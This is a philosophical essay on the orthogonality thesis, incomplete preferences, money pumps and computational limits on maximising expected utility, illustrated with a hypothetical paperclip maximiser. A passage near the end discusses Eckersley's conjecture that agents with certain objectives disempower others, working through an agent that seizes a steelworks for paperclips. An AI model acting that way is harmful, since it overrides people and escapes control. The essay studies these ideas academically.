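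Even defenders who accept Dreier's answer face a problem, because some utility function over histories fits whatever an agent does, as it did for the man who missed the last bus. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, give the simplest way to construct one: assign 1 to what actually happens and 0 to everything else. Such a function would fit the Maurice who dreads looking like a coward and the Maurice who never noticed his cycle equally well, so its existence doesn't explain why either of them chooses as he does. A function that counts paperclips is more useful, since anyone who knows that an agent has it can predict what the agent will do with a new wire mill.

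### Whether anyone can write the goal down

The rule "count the paperclips" covers every world-history only if it is clear in each one which objects are paperclips. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that it is. He asks whether staples or C-clamps count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that would snap on first use, or paperclips in a computer simulation. He also asks about ordinary-looking paperclips that will never hold paper because the agent has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. This last question matters because if an object must have a real chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, the paperclip maximiser is much less frightening.

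Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but Petersen thinks many would always remain. It wouldn't help to scan a sample paperclip and tell the machine to make things like it, because the programmers would still have to say which similarities matter. A new paperclip might resemble the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface. Human aims such as happiness are even harder to specify. So a superintelligence will have to learn any final goal that is at all complex.

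A machine could learn an *instrumental* goal, a means to something else, by seeing whether it works. A paperclip maximiser might try mining more ore, find that it ends up with more paperclips, and keep mining. But it seems to have nothing to check a final goal against. If it changes that goal for a reason, the reason reveals a deeper standard, which must have been its real final goal all along. Changing the goal for no reason wouldn't be learning. Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma*.

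But people seem to learn what they want. Ebenezer Scrooge starts out wanting money, ends up wanting good cheer, and is better for it. One could say instead that Scrooge always wanted happiness and learned a better way to get it. Petersen replies that "happiness" is too vague to help much, and that there is no sharp line between working out what a vague end consists of and working out how to achieve it.

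That is the central idea of *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists in filling in ends that are too abstract to act on. Petersen traces it to Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) and David Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), and takes his definition from Elijah Millgram (2008). Kolnai's title directly challenges the view, which Petersen finds in Aristotle and Hume, that reasoning cannot alter final ends.

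On Petersen's account, the standard that guides the filling-in is *coherence*. In his later paper, he compares it to drawing up a seating plan for a wedding. We score each pair of guests on how well they get on, then look for the arrangement with the highest total, without treating any one guest's place as fixed. An agent looking for coherence does something similar with its beliefs and possible goals. It can't have a goal that both requires and forbids very short paperclips, and it shouldn't aim to make paperclips out of a substance it believes does not exist. Petersen argued in 2016 that coherence is the way out of Hume's dilemma because it has enough substance to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

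If he is right, the function in the decision theorist's reply would result from reasoning about ends, and the path-choice objector would have found the missing judgement. But the defender has two replies.

One comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that the agent's goal is to realise the values that somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The agent doesn't know what those values are, so it considers many candidate functions U₁, U₂ and so on, and scores each history *h* by a weighted average:

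Û(*h*) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ is the right function | *h*) × Uᵢ(*h*).

The agent might be 3 per cent confident in one function and 17 per cent confident in another, and its confidence would shift as it learned more about the person who wrote the letter. Bostrom says that this kind of learning changes the agent's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. On that description, whether staples count is a question of fact about what somebody meant. Some difficulty remains, because something must determine which function is the right one, and Petersen points out that specifying this in detail raises much of the same problem again. But he is happy to call the process a way of learning final values. The dispute over whether Scrooge changed his goal or his beliefs about it then looks more like a dispute over words.

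The defender's other reply uses Petersen's own later view. In 2020 he writes that we could call maximal coherence the agent's true, final and unlearnable goal. This comes close to accepting Hume's dilemma, with coherence as the deeper standard that was the real goal all along. He adds that no agent could seek only coherence. It must start with some wants, such as for food or images of paperclips, and make those cohere. Two agents that start with different wants can therefore reason equally well and end with different goals, much as the orthogonality thesis predicts.

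In his 2016 paper, Petersen tries to show something more ambitious, that a superintelligence that learned a complex goal would probably be ethical. He grants that coherence alone may not make it so. Christine Korsgaard has defended the idea that being a consistent agent is enough to make one moral, and Allan Gibbard replied with the example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen therefore adds some beliefs about personal identity that he thinks any superintelligence would hold.

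Petersen begins with how an agent deals with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman called Hortense who, like the man in Parfit's example, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen takes this to show that a coherent agent has to keep its goals steady and cooperate with its future selves. For software, though, "future self" has no sharp boundary, because programs can copy and divide themselves. The copies and descendants are connected by carrying on the same goals.

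Petersen then extends the connection from the machine's successors back to its designers. A paperclip maximiser that aims its successors at its own goals must see that its designers aimed it at theirs. It can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, and so it will make useful ones. Its designers in turn inherited purposes from others, and no sharp line divides their goals from anyone else's. The machine will eventually look for coherence among the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning.

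The backward step is the weak one, and he acknowledges that he added it to Bostrom's premises. An agent has a reason to care whether its successors share its goals, since otherwise nobody may carry them out, but it has no similar reason to adopt its makers' goals. A son can understand why his parents wanted him to be a dentist without wanting to become one. If the machine is already trying to do what its designers meant, their intentions are the best evidence it could have, but then it had a fairly friendly goal to begin with. The beliefs about identity would not necessarily reform Caligula either. He could agree that no deep line separates one person from another and conclude only that it hardly matters whose suffering he causes.

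Petersen also describes a case to which his argument would not apply. Engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size and the tolerance allowed in each, without saying how to make one, and the goal of having as many of these as possible might be enough to get a superintelligence going. In that case it would have no complex goal to learn, and he says we would still be in serious trouble. He gives some reasons to doubt that this could happen, for instance that the content of a goal may depend partly on the means available, so that an agent with a vast range of means could not have a simple goal. But he doesn't rely on them. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

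The orthogonality thesis needs only one suitable agent, so the exactly specified paperclip is the case that matters. Engineers would still have to settle a few details, such as whether a paperclip that lasts a second counts for as much as one that lasts a century. But the list of details looks much shorter than the list for happiness, and Petersen gives no argument that engineers could never finish it. He does show that most goals people would want to give a machine are nothing like the paperclip goal.

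### Filling a gap by picking

Suppose an agent's goal doesn't settle whether staples count towards it, and the answer isn't recorded anywhere else. The agent might simply pick an answer, without making the value judgement that the objector says it must make.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many decision theorists deny that rational preferences must be complete, and most require only that the preferences could be completed without breaking the other rules. There are often several ways to complete them. An agent that counts staples and an agent that doesn't may both have consistent preferences.

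An example from a different debate, in White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, shows how picking can work. White has a free afternoon and two good ways to spend it, but only enough time for one. He could visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Whether it makes sense to cross the river depends on which he has decided to do. If he is going to the exhibition, crossing the river is a waste of time, even though he would have to cross it to visit Gilly, which is also worth doing.

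Deciding on Gilly doesn't, however, strengthen his reasons for seeing her. White insists on this because otherwise people could create reasons out of nothing. Someone who resolved, for no good reason, to turn all the square tiles in the bathroom by 90 degrees would then have a reason to start tearing them up. So a decision between two acceptable ends can determine which means are worth taking, even though the person deciding never judges one end better than the other.

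The paperclip maximiser can treat staples in the same way. It can toss a coin, settle on "staples don't count", and plan accordingly without believing that this is the right answer. It does have to stick to the result, because if it counted staples on some days and not on others, it would keep undoing its own work. But it can stick to a decision without judging that the decision was correct. The agent could settle in the same way whether a paperclip has to be useful. Humans would regard that as an extremely important moral question, since our survival might depend on it, but this gives the agent no reason to treat it as a moral question.

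Petersen argues that we fret over hard choices because we think one option would be better for us and we don't know which. He therefore resists the idea that such choices are a mental coin toss. The Raiffas behaved as he describes. After doing their calculations, they committed themselves to the result in every way except formally, then waited a week to see how they slept, which would be odd if they had merely picked an option. Petersen infers that behind the separate objectives there must be some further, vaguer value, such as happiness, that people are trying to get right.

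He is probably right about people, who have many half-formed concerns that a bad decision might go against. The Raiffas would have learned something about theirs from a sleepless week. But if an agent has such concerns, they are part of a full account of what it wants, and it can try to find out which option fits them best. If it has none, it has nothing to get right and loses nothing by tossing a coin. The objector needs a third possibility, in which the agent decides what to care about, guided by reasons that don't settle the matter. Specificationists think people do this, and perhaps they do. It is much harder to show that every intelligent agent must. Petersen suspects that any intelligent agent must seek coherence, but an agent that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result can be perfectly coherent.

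## Whether a rational agent must have complete preferences

An agent that tosses a coin to settle whether staples count as paperclips has a gap in its goal and fills it arbitrarily. Some decision theorists would say that a fully rational agent could not have such a gap. If rationality requires an agent to rank every pair of options, every rational agent already has the preferences it needs to choose a path, whatever its goal.

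The usual support for this view is a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, much like the paths discussed so far. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

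- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

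So the theorem assumes completeness and does not prove it. It shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences does not maximise expected utility, but it does not show whether such an agent is irrational.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted, in 1944, that people can always decide between the alternatives in front of them. The game theorist Robert Aumann had stronger doubts, and in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) he called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He could accept other axioms as ideals even though they also misdescribe real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

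Agents always have to choose something, but their choices don't always show what they prefer. Someone torn between two houses can buy one without thinking it better than the other or equally good. We also can't always treat a missing preference as a tie. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, so this person couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

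An agent can also have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options, so the impossible length of such a list is a weak objection to completeness. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when comparing them. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, because it has a method for adding. Similarly, an agent that ranks histories by their number of paperclips has complete preferences even over histories it will never consider. An agent's preferences are incomplete only if there are two options that it would neither rank one above the other nor rank as equal after comparing them.

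### Choosing without a complete ranking

An agent can have gaps and still act sensibly. Take the three routes to paperclips again, of which only Route C harms the neighbours. Suppose the agent's goal gives some weight to harm without fixing it exactly, so that a unit of harm is as bad as losing somewhere between a tenth of a paperclip and half of one. We can describe this agent with two utility functions,

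u₁ = clips − 0.1 × harm and u₂ = clips − 0.5 × harm,

and say that it prefers one route to another if and only if both functions give that route the higher expected score.

| Route | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 108 | 108 |
| C | 108.5 | 106.5 |

Route B scores higher than Route A under both functions, so the agent rejects A. The functions rank B and C in opposite orders, so the agent prefers neither. It isn't indifferent between them. If it were, an extra paperclip on Route C would make it prefer C, but the paperclip would raise C's scores only to 109.5 and 107.5, and the functions would still rank the two routes in opposite orders.

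Economists call this a *multi-utility* representation. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that some set of utility functions represents any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. The theorem requires the space of prizes to be *compact*, as any finite list of prizes is. The set is unique only in a technical sense, because different sets can represent the same preferences. For example, adding clips − 0.3 × harm to the paperclip agent's two functions would change none of its preferences, since that function is the average of the other two and agrees with them whenever they agree.

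Aumann had developed a utility theory without completeness four decades earlier, though one of his theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964) explained in a correction that the theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as two do here, or if one of his other assumptions is stronger.

An agent like this needs a rule for choosing when no option is best. In his paper discussing comprehensive outcomes, Amartya Sen distinguished an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any alternative. None of the three routes is optimal for the paperclip agent, but B and C are both maximal. Sen illustrated the distinction with the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not rank two haystacks. Eating from either haystack would have been maximal, while starving was worse than both options.

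Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires complete preferences, and proposes a rule of choice somewhat stricter than Sen's. He thinks an agent with reasonable gaps in its preferences need not be fully transitive either. It only has to avoid cycles in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next.

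When a small improvement fails to settle a choice, something may seem to have gone wrong, as with the woman who was still torn between two houses after a £100 discount on the seaside one. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) say that such cases need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and that one can argue that the threat arises only if the underlying ranking is *complete*. The house example suggests why. With a complete ranking, the woman would have to count the seaside house as equal to the other both before and after the discount, yet better after it than before. If her ranking is incomplete, she can prefer the lower price and still reasonably buy either house.

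A rational agent with gaps in its preferences, like her, can still have to prefer one gamble to another even when it would not prefer the result in any particular case. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which house's deeds go in which of two envelopes, then adds £100 to the left one. However the coin fell, she doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of getting each house, plus £100. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that in cases like this she is rationally required to prefer the better chances. They also rebut two standard arguments for letting her take either envelope. The multi-utility rule gives the same answer as theirs, since every function that values money gives the left envelope a higher expected score.

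### The money pump

The main argument that gaps in preferences are irrational is that an agent with gaps can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson introduces such *money pumps* with a story about an academic whose preferences form a cycle. The academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, and prefers the original offer to the associate professorship. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

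The paperclip agent's preferences contain no cycle, but it can lose in a similar way. Suppose it starts with an improved Route C that makes 110 paperclips, and a trader offers it Route B instead. The improved C scores 109.5 and 107.5, and B scores 108 on both functions, so the agent has no preference and might accept. The trader then offers the original Route C, which makes 109 paperclips. The agent has no preference between this and B either, and might accept again. It has then lost a paperclip, and both its functions score the original C below the improved one.

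Nothing forces the agent to accept both trades. Gustafsson grants this, and adds that the trader may simply end up having swapped B for the improved C. He therefore builds a stronger pump, using a rule of precaution. Roughly, an agent should not move on to a later choice that might leave it with something worse than it can have now, and cannot leave it with anything better. The agent knows in advance that the trader will make up to four offers and will stop as soon as it accepts one. With figures for the paperclip agent, the pump looks like this:

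| | Clips (average) | Harm | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the start: improved C | 110 | 5 | 109.5 | 107.5 |
| Offer 1: original C | 109 | 5 | 108.5 | 106.5 |
| Offer 2: dirtier C | 109 | 6 | 108.4 | 106 |
| Offer 3: B | 108 | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Offer 4: dirtier B | 108 | 0.5 | 107.95 | 107.75 |

The agent works backwards from the end. If the trader offered the dirtier B, the agent could accept it or keep the improved C, since it prefers neither to the other. So if it refuses the clean B, it might end up with the dirtier B, which is worse, and it can't end up with anything better than the clean B. Precaution therefore requires it to take the clean B.

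So when the trader offers the dirtier C, the agent knows that refusing means getting B. It prefers neither to the other, so it might accept the dirtier C. Refusing the original C at the start is therefore risky, because the agent might end up with the dirtier C and cannot end up with anything better than the original. Precaution requires it to accept the trader's opening offer, and it loses a paperclip it could have kept by refusing all four offers.

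Critics think a sensible agent would refuse all four. Thornley proposes that agents avoid such losses by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, in the simple version of the pump, an agent that has given up the improved C for B will refuse the original C and keep B. In the longer version, an agent that has refused the clean B will never accept the dirtier one, so refusing the clean B carries no risk that would call for precaution.

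Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X. The agent would then have turned down X knowing it could only get something worse, which an agent with foresight would not do.

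Sami Petersen (not the Petersen who wrote about superintelligence and ethics) develops a related rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows it considers whole plans, keeps those that are acceptable when it chooses, and selects among them. Petersen wants the agent to satisfy *opportunism*, which means that it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. This condition is stronger than protection from being forced into a loss.

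Gustafsson considers a similar policy, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He concedes that if rationality *required* this, his argument for completeness would fail. But he does not see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan. When the trader offers the dirtier B, the clean B is no longer available and its loss is a sunk cost. Gustafsson thinks that only the options still open should matter, and the agent has no preference between those. He also thinks that precaution applies even to an agent that is certain it will never accept the dirtier B.

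It is hard to see why an agent should give something up to avoid a mistake it knows it won't make. Gustafsson allows that what is rational for an agent to do now can depend on what it expects to do later. His argument for precaution also assumes that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. A critic can reply that each trade was permissible when the agent made it, even though making both was wasteful. Similarly, two spouses can each permissibly buy dinner and end up with two dinners. Gustafsson would object that a rule about the whole series gives the agent no guidance at any particular moment, but an agent with a settled policy already has that guidance.

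The agent could also avoid the pump by caring about its trading history, so that "the original C, after giving up the improved one" is a different outcome from "the original C". Gustafsson blocks this with a rule about when outcomes count as different, much like the rules Broome considered for Maurice, and argues that it is irrational to care for its own sake about whether one has been money-pumped. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. A defender of the path-choice reply who thinks that a rational agent may have any final goal cannot easily use his argument, because an agent whose final goal includes never being money-pumped would break Gustafsson's rule.

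Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the theorem's other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume completeness. If Gustafsson's argument for completeness fails, these arguments do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

### Whether completing its preferences would pay

An agent that never loses anything through gaps in its preferences might still gain by closing them, and Wentworth has argued that it would. In his example, half the time the agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time it has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If it makes only the swaps it strictly prefers, it refuses both and ends up with mushroom or anchovy, each half the time. If it commits beforehand to making both swaps, it ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. Its chance of anchovy is the same, but it now gets pepperoni,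 which it prefers, instead of mushroom. An agent that kept this commitment would behave as though it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete ranking.

The paperclip agent faces the same pressure whenever it makes more than one decision about harm. Suppose it can prevent 5 units of harm at one factory by giving up 1 paperclip, and another 5 units at a second factory by giving up 2. Under u₁, preventing 5 units is worth only half a paperclip, so both trades are bad. Under u₂, it is worth two and a half paperclips, so both are good. Each trade is therefore optional on its own. But if the agent tosses a coin for each, it has a one-in-four chance of making only the second trade, and would then have given up 2 paperclips to prevent as much harm as it could have prevented by giving up 1. Over many such decisions, an agent does best by using roughly the same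 exchange rate between paperclips and harm throughout, and an agent that always did so would behave much like one with a single utility function.

But an agent can get these gains without changing its preferences if it compares whole plans. "Make both swaps" is better than "make neither" under every utility function that ranks pepperoni above mushroom, wherever it places anchovy. Likewise, "buy only the cheap reduction" is better than "buy only the expensive one" under both of the paperclip agent's functions. The agent can reject the worse plans, pick any remaining plan, and stick to it.

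A defender of completion can say that this concedes the point in practice. Researchers call it *trammelling* when an agent's policy restricts it until it acts as if it had fewer gaps in its preferences. An agent that has given up the improved C for B will then always refuse the original C, although it never ranked B above the original C. Each option it turns down can close more gaps in this way. In a discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a commenter objected that Sami Petersen's proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the moment the agent starts.

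The commenter may be right about decisions the agent foresees. The agent's plan may settle all of them, and an observer may then be unable to tell the agent from one with complete preferences. But a plan need not settle choices it doesn't cover, and the agent could have adopted a different plan. Any price between a tenth of a paperclip and half of one would have kept the factories from wasting paperclips. Even if a rational agent must eventually settle on a single price, rationality does not determine which price in that range.

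### Taylor and Eckersley on incomplete goals

Jessica Taylor thinks that greater intelligence pushes agents towards complete and consistent preferences, which they reach only in the limit. Maximising expected utility in a complicated environment takes more computation than any real agent has, so less intelligent agents tend to have preferences that are far from satisfying the axioms. Money pumps give more intelligent agents a reason to come closer to satisfying them. She concludes that intelligence and values are not as independent as the strong form of the orthogonality thesis requires, since it would be awkward to give a simple agent the preferences of an ideal one, or the reverse. She thinks this casts some doubt on the weak form too.

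Taylor calls this *obliqueness* because intelligence changes values without making all agents' values converge. The theory of ideal agents does not specify a utility function, and she sees nothing that would force every agent towards the same one. She models limited reasoning with *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. Even for statements that no proof can settle, further reasoning changes these probabilities to fit the others, but they need not end up at any particular value. Taylor suspects that values behave similarly. An agent that thinks longer notices symmetries it had missed, or adopts a more accurate picture of the world, and adjusts what it wants to fit. She roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees from lining up completely, but admits it is unclear what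 this would measure.

If Taylor is right, a real agent will often choose before it has a complete ranking, and further thought may change its goal as well as its plan. That would count against the claim that the agent had a complete utility function all along. It would count less against the claim that *some* highly intelligent agent could want paperclips, because putting preferences in order does not by itself favour a humane goal over a pointless one. Taylor's argument also depends partly on how much pressure money pumps put on agents to complete their preferences. If Thornley is right that a simple policy can protect an agent with incomplete preferences, that pressure is weaker than Taylor supposes.

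Peter Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that designers should sometimes leave gaps in a system's preferences on purpose. He is concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions about people, for instance by allocating doctors' time. He starts from proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy at once several principles that most people find compelling.

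One of these proofs, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly like this. We start with a population of very happy people. If we make them happier still and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living, the result seems no worse. We then replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone has the same low welfare, slightly above that of the people we added. If we added enough people, this seems at least as good, because it is more equal. Raising everyone's welfare a little makes it better. By these steps, a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than the happy one we started with. Yet it also seems plausible that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of that kind, however large.

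Eckersley responds by letting some of these comparisons have no answer. He proves that at least two must have no answer, because if only one did, the others would form a chain that settles it by transitivity. Alternatively, a system could give each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better. For a cycle of *n* principles, at least one principle would then have a chance of at least 1/*n* of being violated, whatever probabilities the system assigned. With four principles, that minimum is 25 per cent.

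Eckersley admits that it is hard to say what a system should do when it is torn between options. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better action or do research to break the tie, but he considers none of these ideal. Under Sen's rule, such a system can always take an option that no other option beats, so the difficulty is less severe than Eckersley suggests when he describes the system as unable to act. But patients would understandably be troubled if a system allocated doctors' time by coin toss.

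Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and the paperclip agent suggests that the kind of uncertainty matters. Its utility functions give harm different weights, but both increase with the number of paperclips. If seizing a steelworks would produce enough paperclips to outweigh the harm, with each unit of harm counted as half a paperclip, then seizing it would score higher on both functions. Gaps in an agent's preferences restrain it only where its functions rank options differently, so the functions would have to differ on much more than how much harm counts.

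### The choice between B and C

After rejecting Route A, the paperclip agent still has to take B or C. Neither its goal nor any requirement of rationality considered here favours one over the other. It can toss a coin, as it did over staples, and whichever route it takes, it will not have passed up a better one.

The coin toss matters to the agent in a way it would not if the routes were tied, because taking C loses 1.5 points on u₂ and taking B loses half a point on u₁. But every weight on harm from 0.1 to 0.5 fits the agent's goal equally well, unless that goal includes getting the weight right.

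If the agent then settles on a weight of 0.15, it will take C, and if it settles on 0.3, it will take B. The objector can fairly say that the agent now acts on a ranking that came from neither its original goal nor its rationality. But the agent can get that ranking by tossing a coin, so it doesn't need the kind of value judgement that premise 3 of the objection requires.

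## What an agent with limited computation can rank

So far, the paperclip agent has mostly had only three routes to compare. A real machine is a *bounded agent*, with limited memory, time and computing power, and it has more paths open to it than it could ever examine. To use a utility function over world-histories, it might have to store the ranking, calculate the utility of a history described to it, or find the path with the highest expected utility. An agent could store the ranking easily and apply it to any history instantly, yet still be unable to find the best path.

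### Tables and rules

Suppose an agent runs for 50 steps. At each step it takes one of 10 actions and then receives one of 10 observations, so there are 100 possibilities per step and 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible histories. The agent could not store a table of every history's utility even if it could fit one entry on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

But the agent can rank the histories with a short program instead of a table. Suppose one of the ten observations is a new paperclip dropping into a tray. A few lines of code can count how often that observation occurs in any history, giving a number from 0 to 50. The agent can then rank any two of the 10¹⁰⁰ histories by comparing their counts.

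Most rankings need programs too long for any physical agent to store. This is true even of rankings that only sort histories into better and worse. Each of the 10¹⁰⁰ histories can go into either class, so there are 2^(10¹⁰⁰) such rankings. A program is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ strings of up to *b* bits. An agent that stored one bit in each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms could therefore choose among fewer than 2^(10⁸⁰ + 1) programs. The fraction of rankings these could cover, written as a decimal, would begin with far more zeros than there are atoms. To cover even half the rankings, the agent would need programs of nearly 10¹⁰⁰ bits. That is about one bit per history, as much as a table listing the class of every history would take.

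So "almost any final goal" in the orthogonality thesis can't mean most of the rankings that exist mathematically. Nearly all of these have no pattern and can be specified only by listing them in full. Armstrong rules them out by excluding goals so complicated that they cripple the agent. This exclusion weakens the thesis little, since arguments about paperclips weren't about such goals. But it means that a bounded agent can have a complete utility function only if some fairly compact rule generates it.

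### A short rule that no agent could follow

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky sums up the orthogonality thesis as the claim that agents are as tractable as their goals. He illustrates the tractability condition with an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that turns any computer file into 512 bits. Changing a single letter of the file changes the result unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to get a particular result. Trying one file after another would take about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts on average.

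This goal takes one sentence to write down. If the agent had a file describing the universe, computing the hash would be routine, though long. But the agent can't get that file, and it can't tell which of its actions would bring the hash closer to 0. Yudkowsky points out that we couldn't tell either, even if aliens offered to pay us. Nearly all the agent's paths would look equally promising to it. A value judgement wouldn't help, because the problem is that the agent can't predict how its actions would affect the hash.

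Yudkowsky's qualification covers only the difficulty of finding outward actions that would achieve the goal. If an agent had special trouble keeping itself or its successors devoted to paperclips, and an agent devoted to all sapient life had no such trouble, he would count that against the thesis. He sets aside goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

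He argues against any such special trouble by starting from formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, which leave the choice of utility function open. By early 2017, researchers had designs for agents that could reason about their own successors, but these needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements considered. For a size of 10, that could mean 2^(2¹⁰) steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Anyone who thinks that every AI must end up valuing sapient life would have to explain why engineers could make such a design efficient for protecting life but not for making paperclips. This challenge is fair, but it leaves open whether they could make the design efficient for either purpose.

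### When finding the best path is intractable

Computer scientists have a fairly exact theory of which searches are feasible, and the economist Modibo Camara applies it to maximising expected utility in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021). Camara considers an agent that makes many decisions at once. An outcome is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, each between 0 and 1, and *n* can be as large as we like. For the paperclip agent, xᵢ could be the output of mill *i* as a share of its capacity. The agent picks a lottery for each mill from a short list, and the lotteries at different mills can depend on the same events, such as a flood.

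Camara makes these assumptions about the agent's choices:

- Rationality: they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function.
- Strong tractability: a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can produce them in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description (as its square or cube, say, but not exponentially).
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which number in the list is which, so the agent doesn't care which mill made the paperclips.

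The choices must meet these conditions across a range of menus that includes every choice between two lotteries and every set of separate short lists. Camara assumes that the menus describe their options plainly, one component at a time, so that the difficulty doesn't come from obscure wording. He also assumes P ≠ NP, a conjecture which implies that, for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Nobody has proved it, but in a 2018 poll 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

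From these assumptions he proves that the agent's utility function must be *additively separable*, which means that it is a sum with one term for each component:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An agent with such a function can settle each decision without thinking about the others. If the agent cares only about total output, the function must also be linear in that total. So when an agent has many mills to arrange, the function "clips" from the three-route example passes Camara's test, but "√clips" fails it.

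Suppose, for example, that an agent is siting two mills, and a flood will destroy everything in one of two valleys, with equal chance. Each surviving mill makes 100 paperclips. If both mills are in the same valley, the agent gets 200 or none, and if they are in different valleys, it gets 100 for certain. An agent that counts paperclips scores 100 on average either way, so it can site each mill without considering the other. An agent with the square-root function averages 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1, if the mills share a valley and 10 if they don't, so it has to consider them together.

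With two mills this is easy. But 300 mills with two possible sites each allow 2³⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the floods, strikes and power cuts may all hit different, overlapping groups of sites. Any single arrangement is still easy to score, but if P ≠ NP, no method can always find the best one in polynomial time. Camara stresses that calculating the utility of a given outcome is very different from choosing the best lottery from a large set.

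Camara's proof shows that an agent that could do so could also solve MAX 2-SAT, a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The problem gives a list of demands such as "hire Ann or don't hire Bob" and asks for the decisions that satisfy as many of them as possible. Camara turns each decision into a choice between two lotteries, one for yes and one for no. A random draw selects one demand from the list, and a lottery pays 1 if its decision satisfies that demand. For an agent that cares only about the largest single payment, the expected utility of its choices is the share of demands they satisfy, so choosing the best lotteries would solve the problem. For other utility functions the proof uses more elaborate lotteries, and for some it uses a related problem in which the aim is to satisfy as few demands as possible.

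Without the symmetry assumption, an agent can handle some connections between its decisions, as long as they are sparse. For example, how much someone needs snow boots and petrol may depend on where she lives. She can plan her shopping for each city separately, then compare the cities. Camara calls this condition *Hadwiger separability*. His proof that tractable choice requires it relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

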